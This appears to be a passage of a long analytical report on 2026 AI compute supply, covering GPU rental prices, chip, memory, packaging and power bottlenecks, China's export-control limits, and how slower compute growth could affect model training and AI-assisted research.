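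SpaceX cut rents for small Blackwell clusters to about what Anthropic and Google already paid, according to Parekh. This removed the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce. Anthropic was also giving up 50,000 older chips, Nvidia H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, when the market rate was $6.53. Ornn's index had fallen 16% for the H200 since early November and 24% for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, since mid-October.

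Some of these falls soon reversed. EconoTimes reported that in the week to 28 November, rents rose by 14.7% for the H200 and 4.7% for the B200, but fell by another 5.7% for the B300. A rent that falls 16% and then rises 14.7% is less than 4% below where it started. The two sets of figures may come from different indexes, but they are a good reason not to call this a collapse.

The biggest price falls, of 30% to 40%, were in contracts lasting several years. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, said he had just signed three-to-five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average, according to 财联社. The price of such a contract depends mostly on what chips will be worth in 2027 and beyond, when owners expect a large number of new ones to arrive. In April buyers had paid extra to secure chips for later, but by late November they no longer had to. Buyers could expect to find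 enough chips in 2028 and still be short of them that week.

Large clusters were still scarce. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reported in early December that Musk was still describing sharp rises in rents for large clusters with fast links between the chips. Rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that did not need fast networking. There was not enough capacity for customers who wanted at least 1,024 chips together, even at a premium. Musk rents out clusters and benefits if customers think large ones are scarce, but he also acknowledged that small ones were getting cheaper.

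In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, whereas a provider can divide its customers among many smaller groups of chips, each running its own copy of the model. The low price of small clusters and the high price of large ones therefore suggest that it was getting easier to serve customers but not to train the biggest models.

### Idle chips in companies

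Many companies outside the AI industry have chips they do not use much. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), based on a September survey, found that 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August.

The survey's 102 respondents included both employees and consultants, and the 81% covers only those whose organisations had AI in production. Even if all 102 had answered and VentureBeat had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The respondents also gave their own estimates. Many of them use AI through cloud companies such as Google, and customers who buy tokens from Google usually cannot see how busy its chips are.

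Being idle half the time is also less wasteful than it sounds. Nine hours a day, five days a week, is only 27% of the week, so a chip that serves office staff could be fully busy during working hours and still sit idle for nearly three-quarters of the week. A firm with such a chip might even run short of computing capacity every morning.

The survey counts companies, not chips, so a bank with 10,000 GPUs counts the same as a firm with eight. This makes it impossible to work out how much of the world's capacity is idle. The bank also couldn't use its spare chips to get around Anthropic's caps, because Anthropic does not let customers run Claude on their own machines. It could run an open-weight model, which anyone may download, if its staff were happy to use one.

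Even so, the result suggests that most companies are not waiting for chips. Only 10% of respondents had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance department had approved, but 63% planned to adopt a new, additional or replacement computing platform within a year. Some companies with idle chips were probably about to buy more before finding enough work for the ones they had.

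### When capacity was the limit, and for whom

In the spring of 2026, serving capacity was the main limit on AI use for people who ran agents for much of the day and for start-ups that served their customers from rented chips. Both groups had work ready and would have used extra capacity at once. The start-ups faced a shortage by February, when on-demand H100s sold out. Claude subscribers felt the shortage most from late March.

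The end of the shortage is harder to date. SemiAnalysis found that buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to open before late summer, and rents for the newest chips kept rising well into the autumn. By November, however, customers buying tokens were getting more for their money and using far more tokens. Small clusters had become easier for start-ups to find by the end of that month, but clusters of a thousand or more linked chips had not.

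Most users never reached this limit. A person who asked ChatGPT a few questions a day lost Sora and little else. Large firms could usually pay by the token if a subscription ran out. The software company that doubled its engineers' output by April 2026 did not cap their tokens, even during the worst of the shortage, and the doubling still took ten months. More chips would have made almost no difference to a typical insurer or retailer that spring.

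Because a few heavy users account for so many tokens, the shortage could still limit the total work AI did, but it had much less effect on the number of people using AI. The shortage also made money more important. Newman knew of engineers who spent hundreds of dollars a day on coding agents, and warned that people and companies that couldn't afford this might struggle to compete.

China had a more serious problem. Newman wrote that American export controls on chips had left it with too few data centres to support anything like the intensity of use emerging in the United States. Even with the skills, the software and a good open-weight model, Chinese users might not be able to run agents all day on the scale that American programmers did.

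## What limits how fast chips, memory and power can be added?

A developer short of computing capacity can sometimes take over another company's, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but the world's total capacity grows only when suppliers at several stages all deliver.

| Stage | What it provides | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Processors, made on thin discs of silicon called wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan |
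| Advanced packaging | A base that joins processors and memory into one chip | TSMC, then Intel and specialists such as Amkor |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacks of memory fast enough to keep a processor busy | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Data centre | A building with racks, cooling and wiring | Cloud companies and some AI developers |
| Power | A grid connection or generators on the site | Utilities; GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for large gas turbines |

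### Fast growth that can still fall short

Epoch AI measures AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world had more than 15 million by January 2026, and that they needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses.

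Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Newman's doubling time of seven months matches an older Epoch AI estimate for the years since 2022, which Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At the slower pace of the latest estimate, new chips alone would take five years to provide the hundredfold increase in Heim's example, rather than just under four.

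In the same essay for Second Thoughts, Newman wrote that AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. That would require doubling roughly every five months. Doubling every seven months would give only about a 170-fold increase by May 2026, when the essay appeared, so the thousandfold figure is best ignored.

Total capacity can grow faster than sales for a while. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so suppliers added about 10 million H100 equivalents to the existing 5 million. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 25 million, the total will reach 40 million, about 2.7 times the 2025 total, ignoring retired chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so its share of the total rose.

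Even this growth can leave customers short. For example, if capacity starts at 100 units and demand at 60, and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year while demand grows fivefold, then after one year capacity is 250 and demand is 300. After two years, capacity has grown more than sixfold, to 625, but covers only 42% of demand.

The result depends heavily on how one measures capacity. Most counts use the number of calculations a chip can do per second, but a chip running an agent may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for this, and its *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for calculations alone. With 4.6-fold growth, the imaginary provider would end its first year with 460 units of capacity and no shortage. Better memory in newer chips is probably one reason customers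 could buy so many more tokens by the autumn of 2026.

### Wafers

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2026, it forecast that its sales would grow by nearly 30% that year (TSMC, 2026). It raised the forecast to just over 40% in July and to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The January forecast was probably too cautious.

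TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. That estimate is for a new manufacturing process, and TSMC can add a factory for an existing process sooner. In October it announced an extra factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). That is less than two years away. Adding a factory can't be much quicker because a finished building still needs its machines installed. Builders had finished TSMC's second Arizona factory by January 2026, but the company expects production to start there only in the third quarter of 2027.

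In the meantime, TSMC is converting machines from its older 5-nanometre process and getting more wafers out of its existing factories. It had nearly 20 factories under construction in October.

AI could also take wafers from other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into products such as phones. If the number of wafers used for AI doubled every year while total output grew by 25%, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to about half in 2028, and by 2030 AI would need more wafers than the world made. Those growth rates are illustrative, but Newman reports a common view that AI will be using most advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. After that, AI could not keep growing at the same rate by taking wafers from other products.

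### Why a chipmaker won't build for every forecast

Heim told Scientific American that if TSMC built a factory without a customer and kept it less than 80% busy, the company would go bankrupt. He also said that TSMC thinks Sam Altman is crazy when he asks for 100 times more chips.

The reasoning is sound even if bankruptcy is an exaggeration. An imaginary factory that costs $20 billion and lasts five years costs $4 billion a year whether or not it runs. At full output it earns $5 billion a year after paying for materials and energy, which leaves a profit of $1 billion. It breaks even at 80% of full output and loses $4 billion a year when idle. If the factory will be either full or idle, the chipmaker should build it only if the chance of filling it is above 80%. An AI developer might lose far more than $1 billion a year without the chips, but the chipmaker doesn't bear that loss.

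TSMC is in a much safer position. Its operating profit was 58.7% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue could fall by more than half before it made a loss, even if none of its costs fell. It also had about $126 billion in cash and securities. If it overbuilds, it risks several years of poor returns on very expensive factories. In January Wei said that investing $52–56 billion without care would be a "big disaster", and that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. By July he had raised the budget to $60–64 billion.

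Customers' forecasts can add up to more chips than the market needs, because the customers compete with one another. If three AI developers each expect to win half the market, together they will order enough chips for one and a half markets, although each forecast may be honest. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC discounts the total and checks whether data centres are ready for the chips.

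TSMC could reduce its risk by charging much more, but it has chosen not to. Wei told shareholders that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). In July he argued that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold increase. The policy protects TSMC's relationships with its customers, but it also means that the company has to choose who gets scarce wafers instead of allocating them by price.

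Gas turbine makers are cautious for a different reason. Heim said their industry had been flat for a decade before AI companies started asking for several times as many turbines. A manufacturer that expanded for a brief boom could be left with an idle factory for much longer than the boom lasted.

### Packaging and memory

TSMC's main advanced packaging method, CoWoS, places processors and memory side by side on a layer of silicon that carries data between them. In July, Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

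TSMC plans to increase CoWoS packaging capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Doubling in one to two years is fast for a factory but slower than the recent growth in AI computing power. Other packaging firms, or chips that do more work per package, would have to make up the difference. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together get only 10% to 20% of TSMC's investment budget.

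Memory is harder to expand. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*, expects the bottleneck to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Such offers shift the risk of an idle factory to the customer, but the factory still takes a long time to build. Heim said memory makers were also short of clean-room space, the dust-free halls where they make chips.

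A memory maker can convert ordinary memory lines to make HBM, but it needs special machines. HBM consists of eight or twelve layers of memory on a base, joined by wires that run vertically through the silicon. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies the equipment for making these connections as the main bottleneck in conversion. The connections also take up space. One of SK Hynix's ordinary memory chips held 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3, an earlier generation. The newsletter Memorandum reports a larger gap for more recent memory, with HBM using about three times as much wafer capacity per bit.

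Every HBM stack therefore displaces more memory for phones and laptops than it contains. Newman cites one analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of all capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If that is right, AI's share cannot double again after 2027. Any large increase would have to come from new memory factories or from designs that use less memory.

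### Buildings and electricity

Builders can put up a data centre faster than chipmakers can develop a new manufacturing process. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre alone, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion.

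Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. At these rates, computing power per watt at the largest sites rises about 1.4-fold a year. More efficient chips help, but the largest sites still need more than twice as much electricity each year.

Getting that electricity can take much longer than constructing the building. One cloud company told Wei in January that it had begun planning for power five or six years earlier. On that schedule, a company that started planning after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would get its power in 2027 or 2028. In a July 2025 white paper, Anthropic projected that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, about five times what all the world's AI chips were using in January 2026.

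A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. But it then has to wait for turbines, which utilities also need to supply their customers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in October 2025 that a company could end up with chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked enough warm shells, which are buildings with power and cooling already in place. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, in a remark quoted by Tunguz.

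Cloud companies told Wei almost the opposite three months later, saying that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck and that he need not worry about anything else. Both accounts may be true, since some companies had planned their power better than others. A cloud company asking TSMC for more chips also has a reason to play down its power problems. TSMC has since sent its own teams to check construction and electricity at American data centres, and Wei reported in October that the results were good. These checks are better evidence than customers' assurances, but TSMC wants investors to believe its chips will be used.

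### From packaging to memory

Packaging and memory were the tightest parts of the chip supply chain in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity (CoWoS) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, so they could not take much more from other buyers. Epoch AI considers advanced wafers less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025 because phones and other products used so many of them that AI chip designers had room to take a larger share. For Microsoft, buildings with power were scarcer than chips by autumn 2025.

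According to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, the main limit had moved from packaging to the allocation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2026. Wei's July remark about packaging does not entirely fit this account. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was short of packaging and of its two most advanced kinds of wafer.

Memory still looks like the scarcest of the three. TSMC has firm plans to double its packaging capacity and can outsource some of the work, while no HBM maker has spare output to sell. Profit margins also suggest that memory is scarcer. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. This gap slightly exaggerates the difference in scarcity, because TSMC has deliberately held its prices down.

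The stages are now so close to their limits that expanding only one would not help for long. If HBM makers could suddenly supply 30% more memory but TSMC could package only 10% more chips, output would rise by 10%. Chen (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*, reported that Wei saw bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers at once.

Executives disagree about when the shortage will end, or decline to guess. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that there would be "no relief until 2028". That date matches Epoch AI's forecast for memory, but Tan did not specify which component he meant in the sentence Tunguz quotes, and Intel hopes to win packaging work that TSMC cannot handle. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because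 customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, according to 第一财经's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

### China under export controls

China has strong AI developers, but it cannot freely buy the best chips, and this limits its computing power. Epoch AI's analysis of customs records suggests that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That is roughly 30 times as much per person in the United States as in China, although American data centres also serve customers abroad.

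Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle.

China's worst shortage is also memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, the country's main advanced chipmaker, could produce millions of Ascend processors a month with less than half of its advanced wafer capacity. But those processors need HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly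 threefold to ninefold. Nvidia's lead in total computing power would therefore shrink only from about 200-fold in 2026 to about 100-fold in 2028.

A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The claim is hard to reconcile with these estimates if it refers to the number of chips, but more plausible if it means that Chinese chips can run good models at all. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips in April 2026, and Reuters reported that it had used them for some of the training, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. However, "training" covers several stages, and Huawei did not specify which one.

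Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are serving popular models and that adoption of open-weight models that need less compute is growing. For training, developers still prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

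Chinese companies can also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud* notes that there are no customer caps on access to American chips through the cloud, even for Nvidia's Blackwells. Nobody has published how much Chinese companies rent, so China's 10% share must understate what they can use. If China were allowed to import three million of Nvidia's H200s, it would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

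The controls are therefore likely to limit heavy use of agents, as Newman argued, much more than everyday use. A tenth of the world's AI compute is enough to offer nearly everybody in China a chatbot. Smaller models let the same compute handle more routine tasks, but they help much less when a job needs the best model available.

### How far substitutes have helped

Packaging has benefited most from alternative suppliers. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's partners have been expanding, and chip designers have turned to Amkor and UMC. Wei welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology because chips packaged by Intel still need wafers, which earn TSMC most of its money. Chen (2026) describes in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* how work moved to other foundries, assembly firms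 and testing firms while Nvidia and its competitors remained short of chips.

Approving more memory suppliers has done less to increase supply. Nvidia approved three suppliers of the latest high-bandwidth memory in June 2026, but early estimates still put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Nvidia's next generation of chips at 60% to 70% and Samsung's at 20% to 30%. More suppliers protect Nvidia if one of them has a problem, but they add little memory when all of them have sold out.

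Buyers have gained an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's figure and about 13% of the world's total in January. Amazon has also secured more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity for its own chips. These designs can provide more computing power from the same materials, and they give customers some bargaining power over Nvidia. But they also need advanced wafers, packaging and HBM, so much of the capacity Google and Amazon gain would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

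Switching to another wafer manufacturer is slowest of all. A designer has to adapt its chip to the new factory's process, test it and wait for capacity, which Wei says takes about five years. Tesla and SpaceX have started a project called TeraFab to make their own chips. In October, Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of TeraFab's capacity, and he insisted that TSMC would have to operate the factory.

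## Will the training of new models slow down, and would that slow adoption?

Chip factories and power supplies limit how much compute the world adds each year. How fast AI models improve also depends on how much of that compute the leading developers can get and how much they have left for research after serving their customers.

### Where research compute goes

Training a model has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a vast collection of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then makes it more useful, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors. One important post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers use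 it heavily for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt a task before anyone can score the attempt. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run further below their top speed during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. If so, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys less computation than one spent on pre-training.

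Before starting the final training run of a model for release, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much three developers spent on final runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
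|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu calculated each run's cost from its estimated computation and typical chip rental prices. MiniMax's share could be as low as 12% without its Hailuo models, whose cost is especially uncertain. Even so, all three companies spent far more on other research than on final runs.

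A developer short of compute could therefore protect its next big model for a while by running fewer experiments. If the final run uses 10% of research compute, the developer can double the run's size by cutting everything else by about 11%. But suppose research compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the developer wants each year's final run to be five times as large as the last. The run's share then doubles every year, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, which by the third year leaves only 20% of research compute for learning how to improve the next model.

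### How much compute developers could take from elsewhere

OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports of the company's projections for 2025, which put training at $4.1 billion and imply about $2.7 billion for inference, giving R&D a share of about 60%.

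Research compute can grow even while its share of total compute falls. If OpenAI's R&D share had dropped from a hypothetical 70% to 50% while its total compute quadrupled, its research compute would still have almost tripled.

Developers can't move all the serving capacity back to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may not control that compute.

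Leading AI developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. The remaining half or more probably served smaller developers, open-weight models and uses such as image generation, biology and choosing what people see on Instagram.

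This leaves the leaders a lot of room to grow, but only for a few years. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. They would also have to outbid businesses that already make money from those chips, so the later growth would probably be much harder than the first.

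Once the leaders had taken most of the available compute, their share could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending each year to maintain fourfold growth. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would need to spend more than $4 trillion in 2029, or between 3% and 4% of current annual world output.

### Lead times are longer, but growth has not slowed

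Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It based this estimate on what developers have to obtain at each level of investment.

| What the developer needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
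| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Long lead times do not necessarily slow growth. If a data centre takes three years to build and a developer orders a larger one every year, a larger one will open every year after the first three years. But if the developer waits for each one to open before ordering the next, a larger one will open only every three years.

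Epoch AI thinks investors will want to see whether one expansion pays off before they fund the next, because the sums are enormous and the returns uncertain. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and if the existing trend continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI forecasts a cluster of that size around 2035.

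So far, spending on computing has sped up. OpenAI's grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and the company then planned to triple it in 2026, to about $50 billion. Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic has committed to new expansions before earlier ones have paid off. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 prospectus disclosed commitments of $542–567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. About $417 billion of this is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Ordering so far ahead avoids much of the delay that Epoch AI expected, but Anthropic has to pay for the capacity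 even if its revenue is lower than expected.

Even with enough money, Anthropic does not fully control its supply of compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic but also compete with it, and it warned in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has begun leasing capacity in data centres built for its own use, with rents totalling $125.2 billion over five years.

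Epoch AI's forecast may still prove right, because the delays should grow with the size of the projects. OpenAI expects its data centres to have a power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, after tripling in each of the two years before. Worldwide growth in new capacity also shows weak signs of having slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that these were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

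The size of the effect is very uncertain. Epoch AI acknowledged that a tenfold increase in compute might add only four months to lead times. It also noted that xAI built Colossus in 122 days, although such projects normally take one to two years.

### What the next runs would cost

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but there is little recent evidence. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5×10²⁶ calculations, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If growth continued at that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about ten times that size. Developers now rarely disclose such figures, so it is hard to tell whether training compute has grown as fast as their total compute.

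Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the compute cost of a leading training run at about $500 million in early 2026 and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They noted that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would make the largest runs about 3,000 times bigger. Studies they reviewed found this technically feasible, with enough chips and energy.

Paying for it would be much harder. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Even if that continued for five years, a run 3,000 times the size of a $500 million one would cost roughly $400 billion. This crude calculation suggests that fivefold growth will probably end before 2030 unless AI brings in far more money than it does now.

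### How much better methods could make up

A few years of slower growth would leave training compute much lower than it would otherwise be. Over three years, fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 125 (5 × 5 × 5), while twofold growth multiplies it by only 8.

Better algorithms also let developers get more from each chip. Researchers often account for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If that efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year when training compute grows fivefold, and sixfold when training compute doubles.

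Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of threefold a year for pre-training alone and 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process. The training needed to match GPT-2 (2019) had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

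The last column below shows how long a developer with twofold growth in training compute would need to match what fivefold growth achieves in three years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after three years at 5× growth | Effective compute after three years at 2× growth | Time for 2× growth to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125× | 8× | 7.0 years |
| 2× | 1,000× | 64× | 5.0 years |
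| 3× | 3,375× | 216× | 4.5 years |
| 10× | 125,000× | 8,000× | 3.9 years |

The slowdown delays three years of progress by about a year and a half if efficiency triples each year, and by four years if efficiency doesn't improve.

This comparison holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to growth in training compute, a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms falls to about 1.6-fold, effective compute grows only 3.2-fold a year, and the developer again needs seven years.

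### Do better methods need more compute?

Researchers disagree about whether training will slow because nobody has measured how well human or AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips. A good researcher might learn enough from small experiments to avoid many large ones. But if an idea has to be tested at full scale to be trusted, hiring more researchers will mostly lengthen the queue for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to settle the question using changes in the relative costs of researchers and compute.

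Evidence suggests that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some methods apparently improve efficiency only in large training runs.

To show how much this could matter, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model:

*capability = the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, multiplied by training compute*

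If training compute is 10 units and efficiency is 5, capability is 50. Raising efficiency to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the better methods need larger training runs to be useful. In this model, even a very capable automated researcher would soon stop making progress without more training compute.

Real methods are unlikely to have such a strict limit. Researchers may also have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a much stronger reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. We therefore cannot use the past difference between large and small models to predict how quickly methods would improve in a slowdown.

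AI might speed up research enough to offset slower growth in compute. Cunningham of METR and his colleagues estimated what this would take, using an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of ability. One unit on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

In their model, a 1% improvement in methods raises an AI model's score by about 0.065 units. If each unit makes AI research 15% more productive, the better AI model adds about 1% to research productivity, which in time improves methods by another 1%. If the gain per unit is higher than 15%, progress accelerates without more compute or people, while a lower gain makes each round of improvement smaller than the last.

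Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per unit. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period in which its score rose by 16 units, and a 9% gain repeated 16 times gives a fourfold increase. The staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true gain per unit for that period may be lower. But Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per unit has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

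Some gains also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. AI agents could make research much faster for a while by finding many such improvements, and then find little more to gain.

Agents that write experiments now also use chips that could otherwise run those experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, though the starting share must have been 1% or less.

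METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before is the best evidence that methods can improve faster without a matching increase in training compute. But Anthropic's total compute was also growing very fast, so the study does not show what would happen if a developer had to cut back on experiments.

### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task an agent can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about two years.

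The effective-compute figures above allow a rough forecast of a slowdown's effect. If training compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold and methods kept improving threefold, the same tenfold increase would take about three years. If progress in methods also slowed in proportion, it would take about four and a half. Both figures assume that multiplying effective compute by a given amount always lengthens the tasks by the same factor. That roughly fits the past, but it is a strong assumption for abilities that may need a new idea, such as learning on the job.

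The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prepared four scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues included in their review. The OECD considered all four plausible but did not give their probabilities.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Limited access to compute is one possible cause |
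| Progress slows | A useful assistant that still cannot learn new skills well | Shortages of hardware and energy, among other inputs, limit growth |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Growth meets no major limit before 2030 |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or exceeds people at mental work | Growth continues or speeds up, with AI helping to develop AI |

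The OECD prepared these scenarios before the advances of 2026. Models have already solved famous mathematical problems, so the first scenario looks too pessimistic for mathematics at least, but it is still useful for work in which models remain unreliable. The second and third scenarios differ mainly on learning new skills, and nobody knows how much compute that requires.

### Data, practice and safety

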